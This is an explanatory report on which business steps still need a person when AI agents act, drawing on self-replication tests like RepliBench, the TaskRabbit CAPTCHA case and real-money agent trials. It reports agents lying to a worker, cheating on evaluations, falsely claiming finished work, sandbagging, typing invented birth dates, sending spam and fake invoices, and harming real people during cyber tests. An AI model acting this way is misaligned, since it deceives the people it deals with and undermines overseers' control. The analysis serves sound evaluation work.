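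In October, Utah went further and approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first-time acne prescriptions, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. Anyone who lists "a doctor approves the prescription" as a human-dependent step should therefore include the place, the date and the phase of any pilot.

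### Spending limits, second approvers and code review

Employers require some approvals that the law does not, most commonly for spending above a set amount. The bakery's agent might be able to spend up to €250 per order without approval, while the shop manager has to approve larger orders up to €2,000 and the owner anything above that. If the agent splits €900 of shelving into four orders of €225, nobody has to approve any of them unless there is also a weekly limit on its total spending.

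Under a two-person rule, two people must approve the same action. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a mistake gets through only if both people miss it. If each approver misses one error in ten and they check independently, about one in a hundred gets through. If the second trusts the first and doesn't check, one in ten still gets through. Agents create a new way to defeat the rule. If both partners in the bakery have given the agent their banking passwords, it can enter both approvals, and the bank's records will show that two people approved a payment neither has seen.

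Software companies often require somebody other than the author to approve new code before release. When an agent wrote the code, it is less clear who counts as the author. If a developer tells an agent what to write and then approves the result, only one person has been involved. GitHub addresses this in its own coding agent by not counting the approval of whoever assigned the task. Approvers don't necessarily read all the code. Whoever approved the release of GitHub's Rust rewrite had to rely partly on tests.

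Banks are still working out their rules for agents. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks* describes agents that could collect a loan's missing documents and prepare the file for a final review, but it leaves open which decisions need human approval.

### Agents that ask first

Developers build some approvals into their products. At its release in January 2025, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked the user before placing an order or sending an email, and it was trained to decline bank transfers. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code ask by default before they edit files or run commands that could change something, but users can switch many of these questions off. It's worth finding out whether a setting or a built-in refusal has stopped an agent, because an owner can change a setting in seconds but may need a different agent to get around a refusal.

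People who write instructions for agents add approvals of their own. Of the fifty published sets of instructions that Macedo examined, 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or performed on a live system. He gives no count for each type. Only one of the fifty relied mainly on a person to check whether the work was correct. These writers seem to trust tests to check the work, and to want a person's approval before actions they might regret. All fifty sets come from one public catalogue and Macedo classified them himself, so the 36% may not hold for agents in general.

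Macedo argues that a person should check irreversible steps rather than routine ones, because users too readily trust a plan that looks plausible.

### Working out where approval is worth it

Where no law or outside rule decides the matter, an owner can compare what an approval is likely to save with what it costs. Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets the action right, *L* the loss from a mistake, including harm to other people, and *r* the share of that loss that she can recover by undoing the action. Let *q* be the chance that the approver would catch the mistake, and *c* the cost of asking, in the approver's time and in delay. Asking is worthwhile if

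*q* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c*.

The following figures are invented for the bakery and assume that the owner catches 80% of mistakes.

| Action | Chance it is right | Loss if wrong | Share recoverable | Expected saving from asking | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder flour | 97% | €60 | 50% | €0.72 | €1 | No |
| Pay a non-refundable oven deposit | 95% | €4,000 | 0% | €160 | €25 | Yes |
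| Delete old customer records, no backup | 99% | €6,000 | 0% | €48 | €5 | Yes |
| Delete the same records, with a backup | 99% | €6,000 | 98% | €0.96 | €5 | No |

Asking a person about the deposit is worthwhile unless the agent is right more than 99.2% of the time. If the customer records are backed up, the owner doesn't need to approve their deletion. Making an action reversible often takes less effort than having someone supervise it.

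The hardest number to estimate is *p*. Ten correct flour orders in a row don't rule out an agent that gets only three in four right, and at that rate the owner should check every order. She would need about 70 correct orders in a row to be 95% confident that checking costs more than it saves. She should therefore approve each order herself at first and stop once the agent has a long enough record, much as Utah plans to do with prescriptions. She may need to restart the count if the model or supplier changes.

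If a mistake could bankrupt the business, she should ask however unlikely the mistake is, because a low average loss won't help her recover from bankruptcy. If the agent usually gets a step wrong, she would do better to take over the step than to spend her time rejecting the agent's attempts.

### Can a company or an insurer answer instead?

Some people would keep certain approvals human however reliable agents become, because only people can be held to account. Spelled out, the argument runs:

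1. Some actions should go ahead only if someone can be held to account for them.
2. Being held to account means having to explain the decision and bear a penalty if it was wrong.
3. Software can't bear a penalty, because it has no money, licence or liberty to lose.
4. Only people can.
5. Whoever is accountable for an action must have approved it.
6. So a person must approve these actions.

Few people would dispute the first three claims, at least under current law. The claim that only people can bear penalties is false as stated, since courts routinely fine companies and order them to pay damages. An insurer can also pay. Doctronic, for example, bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

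A company may also try to avoid liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot, and the State of Utah later listed updated liability terms among its changes. A company can be held liable in place of a person, but regulators have to read its contracts and make sure it has the money or insurance to pay claims.

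The fifth premise is even weaker, because a person or company can be responsible for the result of a step without approving the step beforehand. Employers pay for accidents caused by staff whose actions they never approved, and manufacturers pay for defects nobody noticed. Responsibility without prior approval seems enough for most of what a bakery buys and signs.

There are two better reasons to require a person's approval. The first is that personal penalties may make people more careful. A doctor who could lose her licence has a strong reason to read the file, while an insured company can treat an occasional bad prescription renewal as a cost of business. Utah removed some of that pressure when it shielded named prescribers from discipline. Whether this leaves patients worse off depends on whether doctors catch more errors under that pressure, which the pilot's published results don't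 settle. The second reason is that compensation is sometimes not enough, either because money can't repair the harm, as with a nuclear launch, or because someone is owed a hearing from a person who can reconsider. A rejected job applicant, for example, could get money from an insurer but not a second look at the application.

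## Testing single steps in simulated settings

A component test checks whether an agent can do a step by letting it try that step in isolation, usually in a simulated setting where mistakes do no harm and the tester can start again as often as necessary. The trial is needed because an owner can look up whether a law or a bank requires a person's approval, but not whether an agent can do the step.

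### Turning a step into a test

Suppose the bakery's owner wants to know whether an agent can open a trade account with a flour wholesaler. Before the first run, a tester has to decide what the agent starts with, what it may use and what counts as success.

| Part of the test | For the wholesaler's account |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A folder of company documents, an empty inbox and no existing account |
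| Tools | A browser and email |
| Simulated service | A copy of the wholesaler's sign-up site that emails a confirmation code |
| End state | The site's database holds exactly one active account with the right company number |
| Limits | Two hours and $20 of model use per run |
| Runs | 20, each from the same starting state |

The tester checks the database because an agent's own report isn't reliable, as the journalists who used Vendo discovered. Requiring exactly one account also catches an agent that signs up three times.

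An agent may take a different route on each run, so one attempt is weak evidence of whether it can complete a step. Even ten failures in a row don't prove that it can't, because an agent that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row about once in twenty.

The tester also has to decide which credentials to provide. Running the test both with and without them shows whether the agent fails because it lacks the ability or only because it lacks a credential.

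Good checks take a lot of work. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get the software behind published research running on a bare machine. For each of its 51 tasks, someone had to install the software by hand, choose a result from the paper that a working installation should reproduce, and write a program to check for it. Five leading models passed between 7.8% and 51% of the tasks. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run itself, usually because it had misjudged whether the work was finished. Without the checking programs, many of those runs could have looked like successes.

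Testers simulate banks and cloud providers because real ones would object to receiving twenty fake applications, and because agents can harm people outside the test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned that agents it had given internet access for a cybersecurity challenge had acted against real people and organisations. AISI reported that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then restricted internet access and began monitoring runs live before resuming most of its testing.

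### The GPT-4 tests of 2023

ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, ran some of the first tests of this kind. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes 12 tasks that the group gave to four agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The group wanted early warning of agents that could acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with unexpected obstacles. The tasks ranged from finding information in a file to retraining an AI model, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

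In one task, the agent had to phone a number and say a particular phrase. The testers gave it an account with Twilio, a company that lets software make calls, but left it to work out how to use the service. The testers provided similar accounts for most of the tasks because agents at the time often failed to create their own. This let the testers examine the later steps, but it meant that those tasks didn't test account creation.

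In a simulated phishing attack on a volunteer, the testers intercepted the agent's emails and played the volunteer's part. One agent researched a different person with the volunteer's name. It then got stuck on a web hosting company's page, where it kept clicking the wrong element.

An earlier trial by the same group became much better known. GPT-4 had asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to help it with a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said that it had a vision impairment. This sounds like an AI getting past a check for humans on its own initiative, but ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much the researchers did:

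- They told the agent to hire a person, and gave it a TaskRabbit account and a debit card.
- A researcher carried out every click and keystroke, because the agent had no working browser.
- When the agent planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, a researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint to ask the worker.

The agent didn't complete the login. The puzzle had expired by the time the agent returned with the worker's last answer, and the researcher ended the trial. ARC Evals had allowed this much help because it wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond what the models could manage alone. In the later study of 12 tasks, people stepped in only when a model refused to continue.

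### RepliBench

In April 2025, AISI published a larger set of tests on whether an agent could copy itself across the internet and keep running without human help. AISI designed the tests to detect a danger, but some of the steps, such as opening a cloud account or keeping a service online, also occur in ordinary businesses.

To choose what to test, AISI adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace an accident back to the events that must combine to cause it. Its researchers started from the outcome of an agent copying itself, asked what this would require, and divided each requirement until the pieces were small enough to test. The result, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families across four domains.

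| Domain | What the agent has to do | Example of a task family | Results in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get a copy of the numbers that make up its model | Move the weights to another server despite security measures | Weak against realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power | Sign up for Amazon's cloud service, with simulated email and text message codes | Strong on cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments; failed the identity check |
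| Replicating onto compute | Install a working copy on other machines | Create a copy that can repeat the same task | Weak |
| Persistence | Keep the copy running and out of human control | Build a system that coordinates several machines | Weak |

Many families contain easier and harder variants, such as weaker or stronger security measures around the weights. AISI tested seven models and published domain results for the best five. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest variants.

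Every model failed the simulated identity check. AISI concluded that agents without human helpers would have difficulty accessing ordinary banks. But it expected much better scores on this test soon, because image generation had improved since the evaluation. Models also struggled to build a deployment from scratch and keep it running.

### One success in ten tries

The 50% in these results is a threshold for pass@10, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in ten tries. If *p* is the chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so

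pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

If an agent succeeds on 7% of tries, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. A family can therefore count among the 15 even if the agent fails 93% of attempts.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 52% | Almost 0% |
| 30% | 97% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
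| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

The best model may have done far better than 7% on many families, but we can't tell from the count of 15. The formula also works only for repeated tries at the same task. An agent that always solves seven tasks in a hundred and never solves the others averages 7% too, but with ten tries at each task it will still solve only seven.

Pass@10 makes sense for a danger like self-replication, where an agent might try repeatedly and need to succeed only once. It also suits programming, where an agent can rewrite code until the tests pass. It suits a bakery less well, because a landlord is unlikely to read ten applications and a bank may treat repeated attempts as a sign of fraud. Someone also has to recognise which of the ten attempts succeeded. The checking program does this in a component test, but a bakery owner might have to inspect all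 ten herself.

For steps like these, the success rate on the first try is more useful. If an owner doesn't plan to check the result, she needs an agent that succeeds nearly every time, so the last column of the table is a better guide.

### Results since April 2025

The models in the first RepliBench results are now several generations old. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave newer scores for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These figures are average success rates over ten repeats, so reaching 60% is much harder than reaching a pass@10 of 50%. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the newer one covers only about half the families.

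Models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI warned that the tasks were simplified and that success on them didn't guarantee success in a real setting.

The list of posts on AISI's website had no newer RepliBench results as of late October 2026, but other tests suggest that the weaknesses found in 2025 are a poor guide to current models. In May 2026, the security lab Palisade Research reported that agents' success rate at copying themselves onto other computers in a test environment had risen from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. These agents had to complete the whole sequence, including getting a working copy to run. The target machines were deliberately vulnerable, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,'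 study finds* points out, so the rate would probably be lower on well-defended ones.

Agents have also improved at CAPTCHAs, but unevenly. *HLL* (2026) tested them on ten kinds of interactive puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average on clean web pages but still made mistakes on some kinds. When the testers added distractions to the pages, GPT-5.4 solved five kinds every time and another only 22% of the time, for an average of 70%. A sign-up page usually shows one kind of puzzle, so the average is a poor guide to whether an agent will get through. Both models now have successors.

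Someone compiling a list of human-dependent steps in December 2026 should keep the identity check on it because the bank requires a named person, and shouldn't cite the 2025 results as evidence that agents can't pass the check.

### What follows from a failure or a pass

AISI designed RepliBench mainly to provide evidence that an agent can't replicate by itself. If an agent can't perform all the component tasks, AISI reasons, it probably can't replicate without help. ARC Evals was slightly more cautious in 2023, writing that an agent was unlikely to complete the whole process unless it could do "almost all" of ARC Evals' 12 tasks.

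An agent's failure at one step stops a project only if the step is necessary and nobody else can do it. A bakery whose agent fails a bank's identity check can still open, because the owner can complete the check herself.

Passing every component test is weaker evidence, even if the tests are realistic. If a project has *n* necessary steps and the agent completes each with probability *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, independently of the others, then

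chance of completing the project = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of 20 independent steps, its chance of completing all of them is about 36%. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do better.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) measured this kind of gap for software. Agents built 17 web products through 241 feature requests, and another agent checked the finished products against 544 test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Each product has 32 plans on average, so if each plan had an independent 98% chance of passing, about 52% of the products would work fully. The best result is higher, perhaps because failures tend to occur together in the same build. The gap is closing quickly. Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds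 rose from 3% to 53% on the eight products that Catasta has made public.

Multiplying the scores can also give too high an estimate, because a component test starts from a clean state. In the wholesaler test, the company documents are correct and in the right folder, but in a real project the agent may have saved the wrong company number two days earlier, and then even a perfectly completed form would fail. AISI found a related problem in biology, where models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to join them in the right order.

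The tester's list may leave out some necessary steps. A tester preparing Mona to run the Stockholm café would probably have checked whether it could order eggs, but might not have checked whether it knew the kitchen had no stove.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

A simulated check can be easier than the real one, so an agent that passes it may still need a person when it uses the real service. AISI called its identity check "simple", whereas a bank might compare an application with outside records or ask for more documents. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, criticises earlier experiments for neglecting real constraints such as the cost of computing power. A simulation can also be too strict, for example if its form rejects a small mistake that a human clerk would correct.

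Agents can also pass by cheating. AISI notes that models have searched online for existing solutions during tests and written expected answers directly into their programs. In July 2026, it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can inflate a model's score, so AISI's staff review the runs by hand before publishing results.

A refusal can look like a lack of ability. In the RepliBench runs, some models noticed that they were in a simulation and declined to continue. Others skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical, or said they had finished when they had done nothing. A score that counts all of these as failures will underestimate the models' abilities. ARC Evals overrode refusals to avoid this problem. The bakery's owner should record refusals separately, because a refusal would still stop her project, but she might solve it by rewording the instruction or choosing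 a different agent.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would be harder to detect. AISI found that some models can sandbag when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past test runs for models reasoning about sandbagging and found none, though a few models had noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its intention.

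Weak tools also lower scores. AISI's researchers spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With these improvements, the model could also match its earlier success rate of about 25% using around 13% of the computation. In 2026, AISI reported that raising the computation limit changes how capable agents appear. If an agent fails a step with a basic browser and a low computation limit, the tester should try better tools and a higher limit before concluding that the agent lacks the ability to complete it.

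The choice of tasks can hide the steps that need a person. Some tests of web browsing leave out any site that requires a login, since the testers would have to create accounts and keep them working. ARC Evals kept such services in its tests but supplied most of the accounts. Neither approach shows whether an agent can get an account.

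## Running whole projects and logging every human action

In a whole-project trial, an agent gets a goal and a budget and has to take the project from start to finish. It can expose steps that nobody thought to include in a component test, and early mistakes that ruin later steps. It can also hide human work, because the people running the trial are usually close by and often want it to succeed.

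### Suleyman's million-dollar test

The best-known proposal for such a trial comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Suleyman thought language models had almost passed Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in a typed conversation, and he wanted to know what an AI could achieve in the world instead.

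Suleyman expected that a human would still have to "approve various points, open a bank account, actually sign on the dotted line", and that the AI would do everything else. Some items on that list have proved more accurate than others.

| Human step | Did Suleyman expect it? | What trials have found since |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a bank account | Yes | Organisers still supply the account, and the bank still needs a named person |
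| Signing | Yes | Agents have agreed to some contracts themselves, such as the Stockholm café's electricity contract, though a company stands behind them |
| Approving | Yes | It depends on the operator: some agents must ask before every purchase and others never have to |
| Packing, stocking and delivering | Not in his list | People do it in every trial that involves physical goods |
| Catching and undoing the agent's mistakes | Partly: he imagined a few managers who would "double-check" | Staff have stopped an illegal contract and cancelled thousands of dollars of false invoices |

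Suleyman thought an AI might pass within two years, by mid-2025. Nobody has reported a pass, but few trials have come close to his conditions. Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, did start with $100,000, but it had to pay rent and staff. His wording also doesn't specify whether "make" means revenue or profit. If it means revenue, a shop that bought goods for $1.1 million and sold them for $1 million would pass.

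### Setting up a trial and keeping the log

Suppose the bakery's owner wants to know whether an agent can run a side business that sells sourdough kits by post. She could organise the trial like this:

1. Fix the goal. "Make €300 of profit in 30 days, after postage, advertising and the cost of running the model" can be checked. "Grow the business" can't.
2. Fix the budget and tools, and list everything that already exists, including accounts, a website and regular customers.
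3. Write down what people will do, what they will do only if the agent asks, and what would make them stop the trial. Date this plan and leave it alone afterwards.
4. Log every intervention when it happens, with the time, the reason and whether the agent asked for it.
5. Publish the log together with the plan, even if the business fails.

A log from her trial might contain these entries:

| When | What the person did | Minutes | Reason | Did the agent ask? | In the plan? |
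|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 10:00 | Opened a business account and took a selfie for the bank | 35 | Identity check | No, the trial hadn't started | Yes |
| Day 2, 14:10 | Passed on a code that a website sent to her phone | 2 | Identity check | Yes | Yes |
| Day 5, 09:30 | Approved a €420 order for jars | 4 | Her own spending limit | Yes | Yes |
| Day 9, 16:45 | Packed and posted 14 kits | 50 | Needs a body | Yes | Yes |
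| Day 12, 11:20 | Told the agent that it was advertising wheat flour as gluten-free | 15 | The agent missed its own mistake | No | No |
| Day 17, 08:05 | Restarted the agent, which had stopped overnight | 6 | Technical fault | No | No |

The entries for days 12 and 17 are the easiest to miss. The agent didn't request either action, so there is no message to check, and by the end of the month the owner may remember both as trivial. Yet without those actions, she might have had to recall every kit, or found that nobody had answered a customer for two weeks. Somebody other than the agent should keep the log, because an agent that has stopped can't record that it stopped.

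It isn't always obvious which human actions count as help. A customer's complaint about a broken jar is ordinary business, but the owner's brother is helping the agent if he poses as a customer to hint that the price is too low. A workable rule is to log anything the owner, her staff or her friends do, and anything an outsider does that they wouldn't do for a normal business.

She also has to decide how to answer the agent's requests for help. If she helps every time, she won't learn whether the agent could have managed alone. Where a failure would do little harm, she can tell it to try again without her and log that reply too.

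### Project Vend

The trial with the longest public history began in spring 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs let an AI agent run a shop from a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which they called Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Project Vend* includes part of the agent's instructions, so it is unusually clear what help humans were meant to give. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat. Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and answered questions for free.

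They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails. The first phase therefore tested how an agent chooses goods and prices, but not whether a real supplier would open an account for it.

The shop lost money. Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Human interventions that fail, as this one did, are also worth recording.

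Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent, Claudius, had newer models and better tools. It could see what it had paid for each item, look up suppliers in a web browser and keep customer records. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and considers this one of the most useful changes. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful, and approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Still, weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

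Claudius had no way to pay for anything, so it had to check with a human before each purchase. By the classification in the café example, this was a permission limit that the operator had chosen. But Anthropic also found that the agents needed "a great deal of human support" beyond that. Some of it was delivering goods and filling shelves, and some was getting the agents out of trouble:

- Both agents were ready to fix a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. A member of staff told them that an American law of 1958 bans such contracts.
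- Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, until another employee explained that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum.
- During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, Claudius accepted an employee's unproven claim about how colleagues had voted. It then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that a different employee had been elected to the job, so the project's overseers had to take back control.

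Nobody could have put these in a plan. Colleagues caught the first two because they happened to be reading the chat, and ordinary customers might not have known or cared about the law on onions.

The customers also affected the results. Anthropic admits that Claudius did better partly because Anthropic employees grew tired of pressing it for discounts. When Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters use the system, they talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

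Later models did better, and by the end of 2025 the best ones could run a vending machine at a profit, according to technews's summary of Andon Labs' own account, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026). Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that he doubted humans could do much better. He also called vending the best case for AI, because the business is so simple. A profitable machine can still depend on people. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in different offices. The agents running them could pay Andon Labs staff to help with ordering and restocking, so some of the human work appeared in the accounts.

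### Agents with their own companies and real money

The trial closest to Suleyman's idea, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, finished in December 2026. Agents thought up their own businesses and competed to make the most profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Every business got a bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting and email.

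All fifteen lost money, $2,742 in total, even without the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra ranked first by profit because it spent the least, so a profit ranking can reward an agent that hardly attempts the project. We learn little about whether a step needs a human if the agent never reaches it.

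Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra asked for it 21 times and that Neon did tasks the other models "sent to a human". People were evidently available to do something, and a published log would show what. Since Neon did those tasks itself, a request for help doesn't prove that a step needs a person. But Neon's success doesn't prove that a step needs no person, because it twice typed invented birth dates into sign-up forms. Fable refused to do this, calling it a false statement about identity, and Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. A score that counted completed forms would put Neon ahead on the steps where a real person's details or consent were missing.

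Two trials by Bottleneck Labs gave agents more freedom. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent took over a live iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 and the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. The app gained five users and no revenue. The full title gives a loss of $447, but the agent's cash fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss must come from other costs, presumably the model's own use.

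The company then gave each of seven models $300 and a computer for 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Another model was inactive for over 40 hours. The agents spent about $360 on purchases and about $2,800 on running the models, so accounts that left out the cost of running the models would have missed most of the spending.

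Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices and disabled the email accounts. This was right, and it belongs in the log as an intervention. If a few strangers had paid, the trial would have had some revenue and might have looked like a modest success.

### Experiments that the public can follow

Some operators publish accounts of their projects while they are still running. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a company run by an agent called Tally, which had $100 and 60 days to bring in $10,000. A human provided a prepaid card and set up the accounts, which the site calls "bank-side things an AI legally can't do". Tally chose to sell a $39 guide to running a business the way it does.

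At that price, it needed 257 sales. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Fable turned 1.7% of its advertising clicks into purchases, and at that rate 257 sales would take about 15,000 visitors. Tally ended its second day with 24 visitors, no sales and the $100 unspent. It had also found another AI that sold similar kits and still reported no revenue after about 200 days. Two days are too few to judge a 60-day business, but at that conversion rate the target depended heavily on finding an audience, and a login or signature from a human would not solve that problem.

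Tally wrote openly on the site that its off switch, a file named STOP, works in the cloud only because it chooses to obey it, and that its real restraints are the prepaid card and narrow access rights. But Tally writes the log itself, and the entries from day 2 list its posts, visitors and mistakes, but not what its owner did that day. If the owner renewed a password or fixed a crashed session, a reader would find out from the log only if Tally knew about it and reported it.

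The AI Digest project launched the AI Village in April 2025. It gives several agents a computer each and a shared chat, and anyone can watch. The agents first raised about $2,000 for charity. Their next task was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. In June 2025, 23 people came to the event, which was held in a San Francisco park. The agents handled much of the planning and publicity, but a human volunteer hosted it. In a later round, each agent ran an online shop for printed goods such as T-shirts. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, mistook its own misplaced clicks for software faults and published a plea for help. A person then stepped in to encourage it.

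Viewers could also write to the agents during the early months, so strangers' suggestions got mixed in with the agents' own ideas. The Village's public record is valuable because outsiders can find such moments themselves. The models in these rounds are now several generations old, so we can't judge current agents by their clumsiness with a mouse, but any model would still need a host in the park.

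### Scoring finished work and simulated companies

Comparing real businesses is slow and gives noisy results, so some researchers test whole projects under more controlled conditions. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, uses 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The typical project had taken a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver the finished work. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's version.

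At publication, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is for agents from 2025 and is now out of date, so anyone citing the index as evidence should use a current model's score from its leaderboard.

Even a score of 100% would leave much of a freelancer's job untested. The agent doesn't have to find the client, agree on a price, ask what an unclear sentence in the brief means or get paid. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. It measures the limits of the agent's ability well because nothing else can stop the agent.

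Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the benchmark, simulates a whole business. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and deal with late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515.

Claude Opus 4 passed the human baseline on the original Vending-Bench in May 2025, according to technews. For the newer version, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Astra earned roughly a quarter of that. Newer models have come out since.

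The agent is told to expect no help, and nobody steps in. This makes the runs easy to compare, but it is possible only because the simulation already handles everything that would need a person. The machine has a site, the storage room accepts deliveries, and the agent can move crates with a command. Another simulated test, described in The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, begins with an imaginary software company that already has $1 million in the bank.

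| Trial | What people or the simulation supply | What the trial can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Premises, restocking, a pretend wholesaler | Whether real suppliers accept an agent |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Bank account, card, payment service, hosting | Whether an agent can get these, or keep a business going for months |
| Running Unattended | Accounts and a prepaid card | Whether an agent could start without an owner |
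| AI Village | Computers, accounts, an audience | What the agents would do if nobody were watching |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | Finding clients, agreeing terms, answering questions |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Site, storage, bank account, invented customers and suppliers | Contracts, identity checks and physical work |

In all six, someone other than the agent set up the accounts or made them unnecessary, so the results can't show whether a new business needs a person on its first day, however well the agent does afterwards.

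### How "fully autonomous" misleads

Most exaggerated claims about autonomous businesses contain no false numbers but leave out work that people did. Setup is the easiest work to omit because it happens before the account begins. The blog post *Can an AI Run a Business?* is an exception. It discloses that a website already existed and that building the agents took one to two hours a day for about a week, or roughly 7 to 14 hours of skilled work. The business would have looked more autonomous if the post had started on the day the first agent ran.

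Rescues go unrecorded for a different reason. Staff may see them as technical support or ordinary decency, as when a colleague tells the agent about a law on onions. People stocked the original vending machine, played its supplier and argued with the agent about discounts, yet Lichtenberg describes the premise as an agent running a business "with no human input". Petersson makes the narrower claim that no human makes the decisions, but even that doesn't fit the San Francisco shop, where Andon Labs' staff prompted and reviewed a dismissal.

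It is also easy to report only the successes. Suppose fifteen agents start businesses and each has a 10% chance of making a profit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, and that one will get the headline. A report can also mislead about a single business by giving its sales and omitting its losses. One of Fable's companies in Make Me a Million-Bench sold $338 of funeral programmes in about three days, but the company lost $503.

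Finally, a company usually backs the agent. The online episode *World's first AI store manager* (2026) credits Luna with using its $100,000 to sign a lease and hire staff, but Andon Labs signed that lease and is the legal employer. A landlord or job applicant may have agreed because a funded company was accountable, and an agent working for an unknown owner might get a different reply. The company also covers losses that would have closed an ordinary business. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, but stayed open because Andon Labs was paying for an experiment.

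These questions will expose most of the missing people:

- Who opened the accounts, signed the contracts and accepted the terms of service, and how long did that take?
- What did the business already have when the clock started?
- Who could send the agent messages during the trial, and has anyone published all of them?
- What did staff block, correct, cancel or restart?
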